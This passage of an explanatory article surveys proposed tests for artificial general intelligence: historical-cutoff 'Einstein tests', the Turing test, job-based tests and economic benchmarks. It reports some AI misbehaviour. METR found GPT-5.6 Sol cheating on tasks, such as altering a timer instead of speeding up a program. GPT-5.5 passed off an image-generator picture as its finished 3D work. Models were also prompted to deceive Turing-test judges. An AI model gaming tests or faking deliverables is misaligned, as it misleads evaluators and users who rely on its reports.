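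The prompt must not give away the answer. "Why did Michelson and Morley find no effect?" is a fair question because physicists of the time asked it. "What would follow if everyone measured the same speed of light?" supplies one of Einstein's premises. Even the fair question helps the system by singling out one of the hundreds of puzzles that physicists could have worked on. A stricter test would give the system the scientific journals of the period and ask it to find something important. The system could also request any experiment that was possible at the time, and the testers would supply the result.

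A panel of physicists and historians would have to agree on what counts as success before the test begins. For general relativity, the obvious requirement is a set of equations equivalent to Einstein's, in whatever notation. The equations should give Mercury's 43 arcseconds with nothing adjusted to fit, and predict that starlight passing the Sun bends by twice the Newtonian estimate. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains that physicists gave the second result more weight because astronomers had known about Mercury's discrepancy for decades, but first measured the bending of starlight in 1919, after Einstein had predicted the amount.

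This standard depends on hindsight. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was also compatible with special relativity but predicted no bending of light. A system that produced Nordström's theory would fail the Einstein test despite doing excellent physics.

The panel must also see every attempt. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing something that resembles relativity, a tester who generates 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one that does, but only someone who already knows the theory could pick it out.

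### Keeping later knowledge out

Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't work, although it would be much cheaper than training one from scratch on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting leading models to write like people of an earlier period did not produce convincing results. Up to 20% of the outputs contained disclaimers, such as saying that the writer was not familiar with something "as of 1914". Further training on old text helped, but readers could still tell the output from real historical writing. The paper concludes that only a model trained from scratch on old text is guaranteed to be free of anachronism.

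Later projects have shown that restricting training text by date does not guarantee that a model lacks later knowledge. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model they trained on English text published before 1931. They filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but the model can still give details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later information can get into the training text because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and publishers add new introductions and footnotes to old ones. Modern transcription software can also insert recent facts when it reads a scanned page.

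*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the text is known to come from later. That is between 1 million and 12 million words, or roughly 12 to 120 books, and just one of those books could explain relativity.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two ways to detect such leaks, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One is to ask the model questions about events after its cutoff, which it shouldn't be able to answer correctly. The other is to measure its surprise at descriptions of events, which should rise after the cutoff. Surprise is higher when the model gives a text a lower probability. For example, if it gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^−120, its surprise is 120/100, or 1.2 bits per byte. These checks are good at finding leaks about wars and presidents,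 which many documents mention, but could easily miss one paragraph about curved space.

The opposite problem is that training data can become sparse before the nominal cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that surprise rises gradually in a classical Chinese model, starting before its nominal cutoff of 1840. Much of the model's recent material comes from court chronicles, and those covering the years after 1820 were not compiled until 1856. Physics textbooks probably lag behind research similarly, so a model with a 1911 cutoff might be trained on very little text about the discoveries of 1910.

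Modern knowledge can also enter after the main training. Levine and colleagues used one current AI model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, and they admit that this influenced talkie's behaviour. An earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this process. The influence could be much worse in an Einstein test, because a modern grader that rewards promising physics has already been trained on relativity.

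### Too little text for a strong model

Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion.

The quality of old text is another handicap. All of it has to be transcribed from paper, and with the same computing power, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Language also matters because Einstein, Max Planck and many of their colleagues published in German, while talkie's training text is mostly English.

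| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| *GPT-1905* | 1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens |
| *History LLMs* | 1913 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

To see how far talkie could go beyond its training, Levine and colleagues showed it examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write more. It could manage only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, it took a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but general relativity is far harder.

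If such a model fails, it may lack the kind of creativity Hassabis is looking for, or it may be bad at physics. Testers could check its physics first by giving it an ordinary university exam from the period. If it can't solve the standard problems of 1900, its failure to invent relativity is no evidence about its creativity.

### The attempts so far

Philip Ball described several attempts in a 2026 feature for *Nature*, which Zhang summarises in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026). In the most direct, independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it puzzles of the time, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which helped lead to general relativity.

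When Hla asked about the photoelectric effect, one of the model's answers was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light consists of separate packets of energy. But the model usually failed, and much of its output imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

Even the good answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because some physicists in the 1890s already described X-rays as irregular pulses, and the model may have borrowed the idea from its training text. There is also a risk that the model learned from later texts. Hla's model description *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that his standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and he built a stricter version without it.

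The training also contained hints. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to teach one version to reason about why 19th-century physics fails to explain certain experiments. That version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, but the score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Rewarding a model for finding fault with the old physics signals that the old physics is wrong, an assurance Einstein's colleagues did not have. The elevator thought experiment is an even bigger hint.

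Levine and colleagues ask whether a model could discover general relativity, but they reported no attempt when they released talkie. Nobody has yet run a clean version of the Einstein test on a capable model.

### One famous case

Even a clean test of whether an AI could find relativity would cover only one discovery. Hassabis chose relativity knowing that the evidence available at the time was enough to find it, but a scientist working today doesn't know which problems are ready to be solved. Testers would learn more from a range of discoveries, including modest ones. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions that came after talkie's cutoff, such as the helicopter patented in 1935 and the photocopying process patented in 1942. If a system could reinvent the photocopier but not relativity, testers would know roughly the limits of its ability.

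In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the need for old text by rewriting famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and giving them to modern models. This is much cheaper, but a model may still recognise the solution from its training, and the researchers have already framed the question for it.

Another option, proposed in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), is to test whether a system can discover the invented laws of artificial worlds. The system could not find these laws in existing texts, and people could explore the same worlds to provide a human baseline. The paper suggests that if AI succeeded in artificial worlds and historical tests but made no comparable advance in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complex for anyone to find or impossible to test.

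Early results from simulated worlds are discouraging. In July 2026 Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an AI model built for orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang reports that the model learned something about the orbits but never found the single law behind them, instead producing a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. This test of one specialised model doesn't establish what other systems could do, but it illustrates how a system can learn patterns without finding the principle that unifies them.

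Almost nobody could pass even a perfect version of the Einstein test. El País's *El test de Einstein* (2026) jokes that if a machine passes, the rest of humanity will have to accept being ordinary. NewsNowGR reports that Elon Musk made the same objection as Kantrowitz, that a machine that passed would be superintelligent. Einstein's colleagues had general intelligence and could read the same journals he did, yet almost none of them could have passed.

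Like the rule of beating the median on all ten faculties, the test can't serve as a minimum requirement, because failing it would show only that a system lacks something nearly all people lack too. Passing it would be impressive evidence of creativity, though not of breadth.

### Solving problems that others have posed

The other way to test for original discovery is to see what AI can add to present-day science. No cutoff is necessary if nobody knows the answer yet, although the system may still have taken its contribution from an obscure paper.

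AI systems have become very good at solving precisely stated problems. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that in some cases where it disagreed with the experts, their solutions contained errors. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a Yale-led study that found real physics errors by the model in only 12 of 250 supposedly wrong benchmark answers. After the researchers removed faulty questions from the CritPt benchmark, one model scored 94.4%, compared with about 32% on the original. However, the higher score covers only the 54 remaining questions, and a question counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a model with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 94%.

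Mathematics provides harder problems, and mathematicians can settle whether a proof is correct without doing an experiment. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved nine of them, including two that had been open for 56 years. The systems used Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. This removes most doubt about the reasoning, but people still have to check that the statement written in Lean matches Erdős's question.

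In May 2026 an AI system also disproved a conjecture Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. It combined them with ideas already in the literature. This is the best evidence here against the view that models can only repeat what they have read, but the system used its new ideas to pursue a goal Erdős had set.

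The same is true of bigger claims. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. NewsNowGR considers this an enormous milestone but says it still doesn't meet the Einstein test. It quotes a comparison with finding a needle after someone else has built the haystack and shown where to look. Science 2.0 mentions a claim in November that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Even a correct proof wouldn't show whether AI could have thought of the conjecture.

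### Choosing the question

People can be good at solving problems but poor at finding them. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions. Wolf recalls being shocked to discover during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from useless variations, and he found it hard to question what he had learned.

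There is some evidence of a similar gap in AI. *EurekaBench* (2026) gives AI agents 26 long research tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics. In one, different models of the same fusion reactor predict different power outputs, and the agent has to explain why. The agents' explanations predicted data more accurately than those of human scientists but led to far fewer of the scientific insights that experts had listed. An agent might not get credit for a good idea that wasn't on the list, so the benchmark could miss the most original work. Still, it tests whether an explanation is useful for further research, which ordinary benchmarks don't.

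A few projects let AI choose the topic. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest ideas in high-energy physics, pick one and write a draft paper together. They finished within hours, but people spent weeks checking the draft. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, writes whole papers by itself. IO+ reports that an evaluation found coding errors had ruined 42% of its experiments. One AI-generated manuscript did score above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. These systems can produce questions, but the physicist Suvrat Raju thinks they lack scientific taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing.

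The closest thing to a modern Einstein test is a proposed theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on gravity in empty space, written after extensive work with GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+, he claims that the theory gives finite answers where calculations normally produce infinities, and that it recovers both Einstein's equations and a known formula for black holes. Reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit, a mathematician and critic of fashionable physics, called it a "publicity stunt".

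Even if the calculations are right, the preprint is weak evidence that AI can find a fruitful question, because Chandrasekaran worked on a problem that physicists have pursued for decades. Recovering known formulas, like explaining Mercury's orbit, is also easier than predicting something new that an experiment could check. The theory would still need to make such a prediction. Astronomers took four years to check one for general relativity, and for quantum gravity it could take much longer.

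Hassabis's idea of inventing a game would be quicker to test. Testers could ask a system for a new board game, let people play it for a year and see how much room it leaves for players to improve. One rough measure is the largest number of players who can be ranked so that each beats the one below about three-quarters of the time. That number is very small for noughts and crosses, because most people soon learn to force a draw, but more than a dozen for Go. The game would also have to be fun, which the players could judge, but no test could run long enough to show whether it would last as Go has, for more than 2,000 years.

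## Tests by conversation, expert examination and paid work

Developers usually know the format of an exam even when its questions are private, so they can train a system for it. It is harder to train a system for an examiner who may ask anything, or for an employer with an unfamiliar job to fill. The Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, relies on this difficulty, as do several recent proposals.

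### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are the human, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" (quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*). A judge can ask for a poem, then a chess move, then advice about a quarrel, so the game can test a broad range of abilities without anyone having to list them first.

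Turing argued that if people can't tell a machine from a human in conversation, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, mention two objections to the test. Some critics think it is too easy, because judges are fallible and readily attribute minds to simple programs. Others think it is too hard, because the machine has to deceive the judge while the person only has to be honest. Turing suggested that the test last five minutes but didn't specify who the judges should be or how much they should know.

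### A controlled trial

Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the judge. The judge chatted on a split screen with a person on one side and an AI system on the other. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was human and why. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which had a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

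Jones and Bergen gave the AI models a short prompt that contained some recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. A longer prompt added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Software delayed each reply to imitate the time a person needs to read, think and type. To check that the judges were paying attention, they also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

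The table shows how often judges picked each AI system as the human.

| AI system | Students | Prolific volunteers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

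A system passed if its share was not significantly below 50%, the share it would get if judges guessed. This criterion is easier to meet with fewer games. At the usual 5% significance level, a machine that fooled the judge in 6 of 20 games would pass, but in 1,000 games it would have to do so about 474 times. GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on this weakness, because judges in both groups chose it significantly more often than the real person. Llama's pass among the students, at 45%, is less convincing.

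### Why passing did not settle the question

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so most didn't try to find out how intelligent the players were. They most often explained their verdicts by pointing to style, such as a typo. Not knowing something that any AI should know was one of the most reliable signs that a player was human.

When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona and hide its knowledge, its success rate rose from 36% to 73%. The model was the same in both cases, so the increase reflects better imitation of a person rather than greater ability. A system could also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as instantly multiplying two ten-digit numbers or admitting that it was an AI.

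Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person. But a machine can win on style if that is what the judges mainly rely on. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures humanlikeness, and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

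Five minutes of chat also leaves most abilities untested. IEEE Spectrum pointed out after the trial that leading models still made mistakes few people would make, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The most accurate judges said something strange to see how the other player reacted, or tried to make the AI abandon its instructions. This suggests that practised judges would do better. Jones and Bergen recommend longer games, expert judges and rewards for correct answers.

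Turing's argument is more persuasive when the questioning is harder. If specialists could find no relevant difference between the machine and the human after weeks of trying, it would be difficult to call only the human intelligent. A sceptic has much less reason to accept that conclusion after eight messages of small talk.

### Ng's multi-day job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which replaces the conversation with work. A judge designs a job lasting several days and doesn't reveal it in advance. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give feedback while the candidate takes calls. An AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

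Ng gives two reasons for preferring this to existing tests. Developers tune their models to any published set of questions, at least indirectly, and each set covers only a small part of intelligence. The Turing test avoids these problems but rewards deception. Ng notes that simulated typing errors helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the Turing test.

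The length of the job is the best part of the proposal because it tests memory over several days. A call-centre operator has to remember on Thursday what the trainer said on Monday, and GPT-5 scored zero for this ability on Hendrycks and colleagues' exam.

The test's weak point is breadth. Ng thinks a reasonable definition of AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but he doesn't specify how many jobs a system has to pass. A system that could do 80% of jobs would have an 80% chance of passing one chosen at random, but only an 11% chance of passing ten. One surprise job is therefore a poor test of generality, but each additional job takes days of the judge's time and requires another skilled person for comparison.

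### Letting experts look for flaws

In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Hassabis said he would first try a "brute force test of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks" that people can do, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He might then give the system to "a few hundred of the world's top experts", each as eminent in their field as Terence Tao is in mathematics, and allow them "a month or two" to find "an obvious flaw". If they couldn't, he thought people could be "pretty confident" that the system was fully general. Google DeepMind opened a smaller and more public search of this kind in November 2026, a contest with prizes for everyday tasks that leading models get wrong.

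Fridman objected that experts would quickly take the system's strengths for granted and concentrate on its weaknesses. He said people have obvious flaws too, citing his own way of speaking, and suggested looking for one or two extraordinary achievements instead. Hassabis agreed that achievements such as rediscovering relativity would matter, but he still wanted broad testing to make sure the system had no gaps in its abilities.

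Fridman's objection shows that Hassabis needs to define "obvious flaw". Suppose 300 experts each set the system five tasks a day for 40 working days, or 60,000 tasks in all. A system that failed one task in 10,000 would fail about six times. No human could complete 60,000 tasks without a mistake, so a single mistake can't be enough to disqualify a machine.

A reasonable rule would be to count a flaw only if the system repeatedly fails at similar tasks and people usually succeed at them with the same instructions, time and tools. This rule would include miscounting the letters in words but exclude being fooled by a trick question that fools most people.

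### What a search without a failure proves

Suppose the experts finish and have found nothing. How much this proves depends first on the number of tasks. If a system fails a proportion p of all tasks, and testers draw n of them independently at random, the chance that it passes every one is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. If the true failure rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To find the bound, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides:

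n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tasks passed without a failure | Approximate bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A system that passes 300 tasks could therefore still fail one task in 100. An office assistant who did 50 tasks a day at that failure rate would make a mistake every two days on average. Passing Hassabis's tens of thousands of tasks would put a much tighter bound on the failure rate, if they were a random sample of what people can do.

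The experts would look for tasks that the system fails, so their tasks would be harder than a random sample. If the system passed them all, that might mean it almost never fails at ordinary work. This inference is fairly safe for people but not for a system with uneven abilities, which may prove theorems and then lose track of a restaurant order. An expert in topology may never think to test it on restaurant orders.

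Their tasks would not be independent either. If 300 tasks consist of 30 groups of ten near-copies, and the system passes or fails each group as a whole, the experts have effectively set only 30 tasks, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. Experts can also miss mistakes. If they notice only half of the system's failures, 300 tasks with no observed failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%. A two-month search also could not test whether a system can manage a two-year project.

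Testers who sample randomly from a published list of human tasks can calculate a failure rate, but they will probably miss a rare weakness. Experts searching for weaknesses may find it, but their results don't provide a failure rate, so the two methods complement each other. Hassabis's plan includes both a large set of tasks and a search by experts, which makes it stronger than the search alone, though he would still have to say where the tasks come from.

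### Work and profit as definitions

Economic definitions take their tasks from the labour market. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which AI programs have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could then measure progress by the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work is similar, though its charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

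The word "most" could refer to workers or to wages. In an economy with six cleaners who each earn $30,000 a year and four lawyers who each earn $100,000, a system that outperforms only the lawyers can do 40% of the jobs but 69% of the work by pay. It is AGI only if "most" refers to wages.

The value of work also changes when machines learn to do it. If AI systems translate for almost nothing, customers will pay human translators less, and translation will become a smaller part of the economy. A growing share of the valuable work would then be work that machines can't do, so a system might never be able to do "most" of it. Anyone using this definition should fix the list of jobs and their prices at a particular date.

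The $100 billion profit threshold, reportedly part of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, uses profit instead of work as the test. Accountants can check profit, but it depends on competitors as well as on the system's ability. Suppose a company takes in $120 billion from a system that costs $10 billion to run. If a rival releases an equally good system, and the company has to halve its price but sells the same amount, its profit falls from $110 billion to $50 billion, which is below the threshold even though the system hasn't changed.

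### Short assignments from many occupations

Several groups now measure directly how well AI does paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 assignments from 44 occupations. The researchers chose the largest sectors of the American economy, then picked well-paid occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience wrote the assignments, which take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical-equipment company must prepare a quote for a customer using a price list and international health standards.

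Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which, though style sometimes revealed a model's work and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. In the original tests, the experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Because ties count as successes, a system exactly as good as the professionals, with the same share of ties, would score 57% (43% wins plus 14% ties). GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, so its work on these assignments was better on average than that of experienced professionals.

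This doesn't show that it could do their jobs. Each assignment comes with all the necessary information, and the system makes one attempt without asking questions. An account manager, by contrast, may spend the morning finding out what the customer wants before preparing the quote in the afternoon. The benchmark also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialist software or conversations with colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context.

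Newer models don't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own version of the benchmark. The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which a 45-point gap means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took fewer steps, 24 per assignment compared with Sol's 45, which may partly explain its lower score. Astra had been far ahead of Sol on ARC-AGI-3, however.

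### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses commissioned work instead of specially written assignments. Most of its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the files they worked from and the finished work. The projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. They took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

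Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard. Evaluators agree more than 94% of the time, a higher rate than for GDPval, perhaps because so much of the AI work was clearly unacceptable.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

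The table compares the benchmark with GDPval and with APEX-Agents, a third set of professional tasks that Brand and Burnham reviewed.

| Benchmark | Work | Average human time | Grading | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 assignments from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare AI and human work | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI model checks a list of facts | 30% |
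| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | People decide whether a client would accept the work | 4% |

The gap between 74% and 4% comes largely from the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index usually require images, video, sound or 3D models, which AI systems handle less well than text. Project length alone doesn't explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the Index did not fall as projects got longer. The models could not do some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they completed some digital art in minutes.

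Part of the improvement since October may come from giving the systems more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that in the first evaluations, systems had only an hour and little relevant software. By July, the systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts.

Evaluators also have to open and inspect the files an AI submits, because a picture of the work can be faked. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge that had matched human ratings of earlier AI models gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators gave it.

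Even so, a low score doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. The projects fall into 23 categories, and different specialists completed them. If the categories were equally common, a freelancer who could do everything in two of them and nothing in the others would score about 9%, which is lower than Fable 5's score. No human could realistically score 100%, because a second professional given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first. Mazeika and colleagues say they compare AI with a workforce of many specialists, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with one well-educated adult.

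### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability as a length of time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, called its 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a ten-hour horizon means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, not that the model can run for ten hours.

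The calculation resembles item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty. If h is the model's horizon and t is the time a person needs for a task, then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

The constant β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a horizon of ten hours, the model would complete 73% of five-hour tasks and 27% of twenty-hour tasks. An employer may need much more than 50% reliability, and the same model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 25 minutes or less.

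In June 2026, METR (2026) had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon because the model often cheated by breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might alter the timer instead. The measured horizon depended greatly on how METR counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
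| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure is right for anyone deciding whether to employ the system, because a customer who gets an altered timer still has a slow program. But it may underestimate what the system could do if it tried to solve the problem without cheating. Excluding the attempts doesn't solve this, since it leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes measures the model's skill at finding loopholes instead of the skill the test is about.

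The numbers therefore reflect both what Sol can do and what it tends to do, two things Burnell and colleagues want to measure separately. METR thinks how much Sol cheats also depends on the prompt and the wording of the tasks. Clearer instructions and tasks without loopholes would give a better estimate than any way of scoring the existing results.

The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which is roughly true of coding but not of the freelance projects. An 11-hour horizon for coding is therefore weak evidence that a model can do an 11-hour animation job.

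### When ability and earnings come apart

A threshold based only on profit could count a very successful narrow product as AGI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, much of it shown beside search results. A search engine finds information, but it can't run a call centre or design a ring.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose a client lets an AI system try a project first and hires a person if the result isn't good enough, an approach that Patwardhan and colleagues also considered. Let H be the price of hiring the person, M the cost of the AI's attempt, R the cost of checking it and s the chance that it succeeds. The client pays M + R every time and H whenever the AI fails, so trying the AI saves money on average only if:

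s × H > M + R

In the July tests of the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, with a budget of up to $150 each. If it has the same chance of success on a typical $200 project, the expected saving on hiring a person is about $32. An attempt that uses the whole budget therefore loses money on average, even if checking the work costs nothing. At the same success rate, the expected saving on a $10,000 project is $1,580, so the attempt is probably worthwhile.

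If the price of computing falls by 90%, an attempt costs at most $15, plus $10 to check the result. The $200 project becomes worth trying, although the system is no more intelligent. It would appear closer to AGI on an economic test, but its cognitive profile would stay the same.

A system that matched an ordinary adult on every faculty might still be hard to employ. If it cost $500 an hour to run, it would be more expensive than most of the people it could replace. If it made a serious mistake in one of every 100 tasks, a company might use it to draft advertisements but not to dispense medicines. It would also need training for skilled jobs, as an ordinary adult does. Under a cognitive definition this system would already be AGI, but a definition based on paid work would exclude it until it became cheaper, more reliable or better trained.

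## Claims that the threshold has been crossed, and how to judge them

In 2026 four professors, the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI all claimed that AGI had arrived. The professors set out a definition and argued that existing systems met it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang accepted an interviewer's definition in March but gave none when he repeated the claim in September, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman offered no definition. Their critics often accept the same test results, so much of the dispute is about what should count as AGI.

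### The case made in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who helped run the Turing test trial there.) According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, the four define general intelligence by breadth, which is ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, which is doing well in those domains.

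Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers:

1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough for a Turing test.
2. Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two tiers. They call the third tier superhuman and don't require it for AGI, because few people reach it. Hassabis includes Einstein's achievements in his definition of AGI, so he and Chen could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

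The argument's main strength is that it holds machines to the standard people apply to each other. Nobody expects a colleague to know everything or never make a mistake. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that models hallucinate by pointing out that people have false memories and biases. They answer the complaint that models lack bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also regard speed and profitability as possible results of intelligence rather than parts of it.

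The weakness is that impressive results are weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. GPT-5, for example, excelled at mathematics but could not store long-term memories. Chen and colleagues could reply that someone who can no longer form memories after a brain injury can still reason and hold a conversation. That is a good reason to credit such a system with general intelligence, but not with the full range of human abilities, which a cognitive definition of AGI requires. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticizes the comment for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

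### The replies

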